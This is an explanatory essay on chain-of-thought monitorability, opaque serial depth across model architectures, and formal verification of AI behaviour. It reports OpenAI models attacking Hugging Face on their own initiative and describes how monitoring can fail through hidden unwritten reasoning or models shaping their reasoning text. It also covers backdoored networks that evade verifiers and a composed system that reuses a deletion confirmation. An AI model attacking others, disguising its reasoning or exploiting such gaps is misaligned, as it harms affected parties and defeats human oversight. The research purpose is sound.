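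Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a transformer must write out its reasoning on hard enough tasks. Information flows from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, so a result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a written token.

Whether a model must write out its reasoning depends on how many steps must happen one after another, not on the total number of steps. A transformer could work out the result of 1,000 swaps of five cups by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining those results in pairs, and so on. This would take about ten rounds, perhaps without writing anything. No similar shortcut is known for repeatedly applying the rule that halves an even number and replaces an odd *k* with 3*k* + 1, so a model that had to apply it thousands of times would probably have to write out some of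 the numbers.

Researchers call a model monitorable if an observer can work out particular facts about its behaviour, such as whether it is about to cause harm. OpenAI points out that this depends on the observer as well as the model. Reading the chain of thought has already proved useful. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened.

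### Counting the steps between readable tokens

Counting layers is a crude way to measure how much a model can do between tokens, because engineers can disagree about what counts as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses circuit depth instead. It treats the whole computation, including every token that the model reads back, as one circuit. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number.

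They then mark the points in the circuit that people can read, such as the prompt and the written tokens. For each readable point *u*, let *f*ᵤ be the function that computes its value from earlier readable points. The opaque serial depth is

maxᵤ Depth(*f*ᵤ)

where Depth(*f*) is the length of the longest path through the shallowest circuit that computes *f*. The circuit's size must be polynomial in the number of the model's weights. Without this limit, a gigantic lookup table could replace almost any long computation with a shallow one.

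Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

| Layer | Multiply by the weights | Add up the results | Apply ReLU | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums. In general, adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up.

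The figure of 9 is only an upper bound. This network maps one number to another by a piecewise-linear function, and the definition allows a single gate to compute any such function, so the true depth is 1. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable, so published figures for real models are also upper bounds.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, with the longest text each can handle, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these bounds by hand:

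| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The length of the text barely affects the bound. For the 27B model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds only 20 steps.

They also wrote a program that calculates a bound from a model's code. It takes seconds instead of hours, but its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand. They applied it to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks. This model, with 11 billion weights active per token, had a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Much of the gap exists because the model has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48. However, mixture-of-experts designs let developers add weights without adding layers.

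### How depth grows in other architectures

The bounds grow at very different rates depending on whether information can bypass the written text. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *D* the length of the vectors and *T* the number of tokens. The example uses *L* = 50, *D* = 4,096 and *T* = 131,072, and omits constant factors.

| Architecture | Opaque serial depth grows with | Example |
|---|---|---|
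| Transformer | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) | 1,450 |
| Network with recurrent layers | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | about 1.6 million |
| Transformer with 1,000 steps of latent chain of thought | 1,000 × *L* (log *T* + log *D*) | about 1.5 million |
| Model with an unreadable permanent memory | No limit in terms of *L*, *D* and *T* | – |

In a recurrent layer, the hidden state passes from token to token without turning into text, so a chain of computation can run through the entire input. In a latent chain of thought, such as Meta's COCONUT, the model feeds its final vector back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. Depth is even harder to bound if the model has a permanent memory of such vectors, because it can read a vector, process it further and store the result for the next conversation to continue from.

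Linear recurrent layers add less depth than the table suggests. The measure depends on the function a model computes, not on how a chip runs it. A computer can combine Mamba's linear updates in pairs, so the depth grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) therefore rate Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. They also rate DeltaNet layers as only moderately deeper, though the increase is somewhat larger.

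### Deciding what counts as readable

All these figures depend on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what they find at that point. The other is to ask what training pushed the model to put there. The first needs a finished model, so Sheffield and colleagues built their definition on the second. They count a point as readable if it meets three criteria:

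- The model originally learned to produce output there by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Its possible outputs still all come from that material, apart from a few special tokens with a fixed meaning. This rules out vectors, blends of several tokens and newly invented tokens with no human meaning.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different type of data.

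The last criterion excludes cases where a model only seems to reason in English. Suppose one network translates a model's internal vectors into long passages of English, and another translates them back. Training would have shaped the passages to store numbers accurately, whatever the words appeared to mean. Sheffield and colleagues also rule out any token through which training sends correction signals backwards from later computation, since this could gradually replace the token's ordinary meaning with a private one.

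A developer can check all of this from the architecture, the training plan and how it intends to run the model, so it can weigh a design's depth before paying to train it. Tests of monitorability come later, and their results depend on the choice of tasks. The disadvantage is that ordinary later training can't change the measure. If reinforcement learning turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, Sheffield and colleagues still count every token as readable. They accept this because they want to track changes in architecture.

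Ordinary text also counts as readable when it passes through summaries, stored notes or messages between agents. An agent that carries information between passes only in such text has the same opaque serial depth as a single pass through its model, so a loop with storage can make a system Turing-complete without adding any unwritten reasoning.

Sheffield and colleagues count steps differently too. They allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and limit the circuit to 10²⁶ gates. One gate can then multiply two inputs by fixed weights, add the results and apply ReLU. For Gemma 3 1B, they get at most 73 steps for each of 22 layers that attend only to nearby tokens, 79 for each of four layers that attend to the whole text, and 32 for choosing the next token:

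22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

This figure is less than half the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues reported for the same model, so figures are comparable only if the same method produced them.

By this count, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth in these models closely follows the number of layers and grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights active per token. Sheffield and colleagues use this relationship to project future depth. Efficient training requires active weights to grow with the square root of training compute, which has grown about fivefold a year. Depth would then grow by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year, doubling every three to four years. This is an extrapolation, but if depth grows this gradually, a sudden jump would stand out.

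Some jumps in measured depth mean little. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs a small normalisation procedure twice in each of its 61 layers, and each run adds about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200. The procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it cannot hide any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call the inclusion of these steps a flaw in their measure. They are somewhat more concerned about Kimi-K3, whose extra depth comes from DeltaNet-style layers that carry learned information.

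### DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma shows how much the choice of readable points can matter. It starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises them all together in up to 48 rounds, instead of writing one token at a time. Between rounds it passes on the current tokens and a vector for each position that reflects the probabilities the model assigns to every possible token there.

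Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated its depth both ways, using the same program as Brown-Cohen and colleagues:

| Model | Upper bound | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, which writes one token at a time | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read what passes between rounds | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they cannot | 608,016 | 28.6 |

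The largest figure assumes all 48 rounds. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16, which would give about a third of that depth.

To find out which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues restricted the vectors to carry information only about tokens with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, coding and science. In responses to 800 user prompts, more than 85% of these likely tokens, even in the first rounds, matched or resembled a token in the final text at the same position or within ten positions of it. The vectors seem to hold mostly human-readable guesses about the final text.

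DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were also about equally monitorable in tests where a monitor reads a model's response and tries to identify, for example, whether a hint in the prompt influenced it. But most responses filled several canvases, which DiffusionGemma writes in order, conditioning each on the earlier ones. The tests may therefore provide little evidence about reasoning within a single canvas.

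DiffusionGemma's finished text can leave out a step the model needed to produce it. Engels and colleagues asked it for a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs, the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out the following numbers, and then replaced it. The 3 was therefore visible in the intermediate rounds but not in the finished text.

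Sheffield and colleagues still class DiffusionGemma as deep, because its vectors did not start out human-readable. They doubt that methods for interpreting such vectors will work as well on larger models. Engels and colleagues, who work at the company that built DiffusionGemma, also limit their conclusion to this model. Its design pulls the vectors towards real tokens, and heavy reinforcement learning might make a similar model much harder to read.

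### The dispute over Astra

In early September 2026, just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the news site The Information reported that the model used a looped transformer. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice. It performs as many successive layer computations as a 44-layer model but stores the weights of only 22 layers.

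OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra loops. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, a co-author of the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, responded in a statement that Raschka reproduces. He put the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not say how OpenAI measures depth, or whether any unwritten state passes from one token to the next.

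If the figure is comparable to opaque serial depth, Astra's depth is far below that of a model with a latent chain of thought. By that measure, running 32 layers twice is no worse than running 64 layers once. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (September 2026) calls the statement reassuring for this reason. But a factor of two still matters, because at the rate Sheffield and colleagues project, ordinary transformers would take more than three years to double in depth. They add that OpenAI's previous models may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor.

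The same post quotes a different concern from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that the number of loops might be a setting OpenAI has kept low for now and could easily increase. Raschka describes a research model with 3.5 billion parameters that has such a setting, which lets users choose 8, 32 or 64 loops. Using more than about eight loops hardly helped the model on a test of common sense, but did help with mathematics and coding. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following OpenAI and going further.

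OpenAI does acknowledge that Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its monitorability has decreased relative to the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons why chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable in general, and none of them is architecture:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise.
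- Models are getting better at controlling their own reasoning text.
- Better initial training makes models more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

But architecture can also matter. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a November study that Pachocki helped supervise, found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as does better text prediction. Sheffield and colleagues think that greater depth may have contributed significantly to what happened with Astra, but call the cause unclear. Raschka suspects that more capable models make fewer false starts and so write less.

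### Keeping depth low has a price

Many of the changes that make a model more powerful also increase its opaque serial depth. Linear recurrent layers add power with the least increase in depth. A Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can track five shuffled cups, and its depth grows slowly with the length of the text. Non-linear recurrent layers such as the GRU's can also track the cups, but their depth grows in proportion to the text's length. Looping a model *k* times multiplies the depth by *k*, and a latent chain of thought multiplies it by the number of unwritten steps.

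In principle, developers can avoid the conflict by letting the model write more. Written steps extend what a transformer can compute, while its opaque serial depth hardly changes. But text carries much less information than the model's internal vectors. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 16 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits. Writing more also takes time and money.

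Looping appears to reduce training computation only modestly so far. Raschka reports a September 2026 estimate that looped mixture-of-experts models need about 7–18% less training computation to predict text as well as unlooped ones. In other experiments, looping improved performance on multi-step mathematics problems without adding weights, but it did not help models memorise more facts.

Latent reasoning may have a more direct effect on the written text. In an August 2026 experiment that Raschka describes, a model with 1 billion parameters received its previous final vector along with each new token, and it wrote shorter solutions to mathematics problems without losing accuracy. The effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, so it's unclear whether it would matter in a finished product.

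### What a bound on depth leaves open

A low opaque serial depth limits how many successive steps a model can compute without writing, but it doesn't restrict what those steps compute. The bound for Gemma 3 27B allows more than 11,000 steps between two tokens. A file assistant needs very few steps to output DELETE without a CONFIRM, so its written reasoning might give no warning.

Nobody knows how low the depth limit has to be. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving asked experts on circuit complexity, who so far agree that limiting depth achieves little unless the limit is very low. Small increases in depth could matter too. The September post on Astra cites experiments on open-weight models which suggest that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can do tasks twice as long without a chain of thought. Its author warns that the exact figure is uncertain, and that running the same layers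 again would probably help less than adding new ones.

Depth also doesn't measure how much a model computes in parallel, and even constant-depth circuits can probably compute pseudorandom functions. The premise that hard tasks need many successive steps rests partly on conjecture. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning when actions have uncertain results. Theorists believe that circuits of logarithmic depth cannot do this in general, but have not proved it.

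Better training can also let a model do more within the same depth. The bound limits how many steps are available, but a poorly trained model may use few of them productively, so two models with identical architectures can differ greatly in how much they need to write. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want developers to report depth in addition to direct tests of monitorability.

Finally, a model that has to write out its reasoning may still do so inaccurately. A token shows only part of the computation's state at one moment, and readers have to infer the rest. Its role in the computation may also differ from what readers take it to mean. Pachocki explains that OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning text itself, so that training does not directly encourage the model to disguise its reasoning. This makes the text more informative, but does not guarantee that it is complete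 or true. Korbak and colleagues describe chain-of-thought monitoring as imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommend it only in addition to other safety methods.

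## From a proved property to a guarantee about behaviour

Suppose a verifier has proved that a small file assistant never outputs DELETE unless CONFIRM appeared earlier. The owner wants to know that no file will disappear without permission. The proof supports this only if the rule captures what the owner cares about, the program on the owner's computer behaves like the one in the proof, and the rest of the system does not bypass the rule. The proof also helps only if the owner is willing to use this assistant, even though an unverified one may do more.

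### Writing down what "safe" means

The DELETE rule restricts the assistant's outputs, but files can be lost without a DELETE command. If the assistant can also output MOVE, it can overwrite a file by moving another file to the same name, without breaking the rule. To state what the owner wants, we need to describe what each command does to the disk.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) makes such a description one of three components of a safety guarantee. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* proves that the system satisfies the specification if the world model is right, or at least bounds the probability of failure. For the file assistant, the specification could be "a file ceases to exist only if its owner has confirmed this".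 A verifier with a world model of the file system would detect the problem with MOVE.

This works because files and commands have exact definitions, whereas "does no harm" has no agreed formal statement. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person and what they do next, so a specification in terms of outcomes needs a very detailed world model. We could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

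A substitute for harm that is easier to measure, such as the number of user complaints, may track harm well in normal conditions but stop doing so once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a chatbot could reduce complaints by flattering its users. Systems that are better at planning need more accurate specifications.

Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by specifying less. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (everything humans might want in every context). The DELETE rule belongs at level 3, with other hand-written rules for limited properties. Engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write such rules. A rule for a whole system can also be easier to write than one for its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision even though nobody can define exactly which images show a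 pedestrian.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that developers can specify narrow tasks, for example by listing the actions an agent may take, but argues that success on narrow tasks does not establish general alignment. This limit applies to the DELETE rule, since an assistant that always obeys it may still give its owner bad advice.

### Proofs about a model of the world

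A proof that a system meets a specification about outcomes also assumes that the world model is right. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. One of Dickson's examples is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in its onboard software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

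Dickson thinks the gap is even wider for the most serious threats from AI. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require simulating its effects on an entire human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Nora Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will be below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. To test whether a virus could infect people, Ammann suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, it cannot infect anyone. This check doesn't require simulating a body, but it is conservative, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

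This is a good answer for infection, but infection is only one route to harm. Dickson also mentions using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a sequence directly into a cell's DNA, which the check would miss. Each additional route needs its own model and proof.

Errors in a world model also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps. A property proved for those steps then holds in reality with probability at least

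(1 − ε)^*n*

With ε = 0.001, this is about 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. They and Ammann therefore recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a safer mode when observations depart from the world model's predictions. Monitoring is useful even for a system with a proof, because the proof depends on the world model and monitoring can reveal when that model is wrong.

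Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because other people can then examine the assumptions, though they may still be false. How hard this premise is to satisfy depends on the task. The file assistant's world model needs to cover only a few commands. Ammann considers the approach unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open, but a good fit for electrical grids and supply chains.

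### The arithmetic on the chip

Even a proof about outputs alone has to cover the network that actually runs. As mentioned earlier, many verifiers reason about exact numbers. Chips round each result, so the order of additions matters. The common 64-bit format cannot represent 2^53 + 1, so the chip rounds it to 2^53:

(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0  but  (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

A neuron may add up thousands of numbers. Chips perform many of these additions in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together).

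In an ordinary network the differences are usually tiny. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) made them matter by hiding a component in a classifier of handwritten digits. The component changes the classifier's answer depending on the order or precision of the arithmetic. On one graphics processor setup, a network with the same weights classified 98.11% of test images correctly when it processed ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it processed one at a time.

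They then ran eight well-known verifiers on such networks. All eight detected the easiest version but missed both the version that reacts to precision and the hardest of those that react to order. Running a verifier with exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network does not use it.

These networks were sabotaged, and honest training is arguably unlikely to produce anything similar. But a model's owner may not have trained it, and Jia and Rinard warned in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that a verifier which does not handle floating-point arithmetic correctly gives no guarantee against malicious inputs or weights. A safety margin would also protect an honest network, but the owner needs to know how large the rounding errors can be. If a proof shows that DELETE's score always stays at least 0.1 below WAIT's, errors of 0.001 cannot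 reverse the order.

One way to close the gap is for the operator to fix the order and precision of every operation, and for the verifier to calculate its bounds in the same order with the same rounding. Szász and colleagues prove that simple interval bounds are then sound. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the orders that give the largest and smallest results, a problem Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard. Another way is for designers to use whole numbers, whose sum is the same in any order as long as it fits into the available bits. The logic-gate networks described earlier compute only with bits, so they avoid this problem.

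Dickson asks how anyone can know that the computer in front of them is the one the proof describes, with no defects or secret backdoors. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, together with tamper-resistant hardware. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a paper on how developers can document the argument that a system is safe, includes the match between the verified model and the implemented system in the quality of a formal proof.

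### Two correct parts and an incorrect whole

A proof about one component may not survive when the component joins a larger system. Suppose the owner tightens the rule so that each deletion needs its own confirmation. Over the whole history, DELETEs must never outnumber CONFIRMs. Only the user can write CONFIRM, and the system has two verified components:

- The assistant outputs DELETE only if its context window contains more CONFIRMs than DELETEs.
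- The summariser shortens the window when it is nearly full. It may leave lines out, but it never adds or changes one.

Both properties sound sensible, and both components keep to them in this run:

| Event | In the window | In the full history |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes CONFIRM | 1 CONFIRM, 0 DELETEs | 1 CONFIRM, 0 DELETEs |
| The assistant outputs DELETE | 1 CONFIRM, 1 DELETE | 1 CONFIRM, 1 DELETE |
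| The summariser leaves out the DELETE line | 1 CONFIRM, 0 DELETEs | 1 CONFIRM, 1 DELETE |
| The assistant outputs DELETE | 1 CONFIRM, 1 DELETE | 1 CONFIRM, 2 DELETEs |

The assistant has used one confirmation twice. Further tests of either component against its own specification would never reveal the problem.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a related result about agents that combine their capabilities. If a forbidden capability requires two others, and each of two agents has only one of them, the agents can reach the forbidden capability together but not alone. The paper concludes that a system has no formal guarantee of safety if its designers validate its components separately, and that better component design cannot fix this.

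The theorem is correct, but this conclusion goes too far, because designers can choose component properties that together guarantee the behaviour of the whole system. In the file system, we can also require that a summary never have a larger surplus of CONFIRMs over DELETEs than the text it replaces. Let *w* be the surplus in the window and *r* the surplus in the full history. Both start at 0. Each CONFIRM raises both by one, each DELETE lowers both by one, and a summary may lower *w* but never raises it, so *w* never exceeds *r*. The assistant outputs DELETE only when *w* is at least 1. At that point *r* is also at least 1, so it can't fall below 0, and the rule holds for the whole system however long it runs.

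The hard part is noticing that the summariser needs this property. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) examines eight combinations of the protocols that agents use to communicate with tools and with each other. It found counterexamples to 30 of 43 security requirements that cross the boundary between two protocols. The critical logic often sat in a connecting component that neither protocol's specification covers, and the summariser is in a similar position.

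Testing components in pairs is not enough either. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) tested updates to the software around a model and found sets of three that were safe separately and in every pair, but caused a violation when all three were active. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 optional updates can be combined in more than a million ways.

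Proofs can avoid this growth if the method of joining components preserves the property. *Safe Composition of CFSM Systems via Partial Gateways* (2026) gives such a method for groups of finite-state machines that exchange messages. One machine in each group becomes a gateway to the other group. The joined system keeps the safety properties of its parts under stated conditions. For most properties, one condition is that no machine is ever in a state where both sending and receiving are possible. Restricted models suit this kind of reasoning because the conditions can be checked from a list of states. Dalrymple and colleagues note that many AI components have no formal specification, so there is no proved property to preserve when joining them.

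### Whether anyone would use a verifiable model

A model weak enough to verify has to compete with models that do more. The history of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), suggests that this is a serious obstacle. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could be useful in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper".

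The plan also relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress has proved this wrong. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Ammann wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The programme now concentrates on tools for verifying what AI agents produce, beginning with cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple proposed a formally verified firewall as a test case. This approach weakens the argument for restricted models, because a proof checker can examine a firewall written by an unrestricted model without anyone having to verify the model. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still examine carefully.

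But verifying a finished product doesn't help when a model has to act by itself, as a grid controller does. For such cases, Ammann describes a design that combines a strong controller with a simple, cautious backup. The strong controller stays in charge as long as a check shows that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next couple of steps. Otherwise the backup takes over. Designers only have to verify the strong controller's behaviour over this short period, and the backup can be clumsy because it rarely acts. A restricted model could serve as the backup without limiting what the system does most of the time.

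The design needs a safe state to return to and a world model that is reliable for a few steps. A power grid may have both, but a chatbot can't take back dangerous advice it has already given. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks what fraction of economically valuable work people could formally verify. Ammann's case rests on many narrow applications adding up, especially in critical infrastructure. This argument plausibly supports using restricted components in particular roles, but it gives little reason to expect restricted general assistants.

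### "No Certificate for Alignment"

A broader objection is that no useful guarantee about alignment is possible. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, considers procedures that classify an AI system as "aligned" or "unaligned", and argues that no such procedure can have all three of these properties: soundness, completeness and tractability (finishing in time polynomial in the size of the model).

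The argument requires the class of systems to be expressive, meaning that it includes large feed-forward ReLU networks and, for the undecidability result, Turing-complete transformers. It also requires alignment to depend on the full range of inputs, meaning that for any finite set of test inputs, there are two systems that behave identically on all of them but have different alignment scores.

The first theorem is that no sound and complete procedure is tractable. This follows from the NP-completeness of verification for ReLU networks, if P ≠ NP, and from Rice's theorem for Turing-complete systems. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models with fixed windows and finite precision are not Turing-complete, so only the NP-hardness argument applies to them.

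The second theorem is that a sound and tractable procedure cannot be complete. Agarwal illustrates it with systems that output 1 if a number *x* between 0 and 1 exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers. A verifier that tests no input between them gets the same outputs from both systems, so it must either certify a misaligned system or reject an aligned one. Any *n* tests leave an untested interval of width at least 1/(*n* + 1).

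This proof counts only tests, although Agarwal's definition gives the verifier access to the system itself. A verifier that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. Finite automata are a counterexample to Agarwal's claim that the second barrier "would apply even if the model class were far simpler". For any finite set of test texts, there are two automata that behave identically on all of them, but only one obeys the DELETE rule. A verifier that reads the list of transitions can still check the rule for texts of every length in polynomial time. The second theorem therefore holds only for verifiers that cannot look inside the model, such as a customer who uses it over the internet.

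Both theorems also rule out a procedure with all three properties, so the first is enough for the overall result. That result holds for expressive classes if P ≠ NP, but it does not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* also notes.

Agarwal's experiment adds little support for the second theorem, although Agarwal presents it as confirmation. The network had two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, and its output was supposed to be at least 0.5 throughout a square region. Interval bounds certified this on boxes covering up to 49% of the region, but were inconclusive on boxes covering 64% or more. A program could have found the exact minimum, because 32 neurons divide a plane into at most 529 pieces and the network is linear on each, so it is enough to check the corners of the pieces. The failure therefore shows that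 interval bounds are loose. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may not have had the property.

The paper is most useful where it explains what remains possible when one requirement is relaxed. Solvers can be sound and complete for moderate-sized components if they have no time limit. An evaluator that gives up soundness can still offer statistical assurance. If *n* random inputs produce no violation, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3/*n*, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million tests without a violation. This assumes that future inputs resemble the tested ones. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would make an earlier safety record less reliable. The evaluator must also be able to recognise a violation,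 which is easy for DELETE but requires an imperfect substitute measure for alignment in general.

A verifier that is not complete over all inputs can still prove a property for a bounded set of them. Agarwal warns that ensuring this set covers real use may be harder than carrying out the proof. In a narrow role, the operator can enforce the limit with a small program that rejects every input outside the verified set. This restricts an assistant very little if it already accepts only a fixed list of commands, but an assistant that has to read ordinary email would have to reject most of what it receives.
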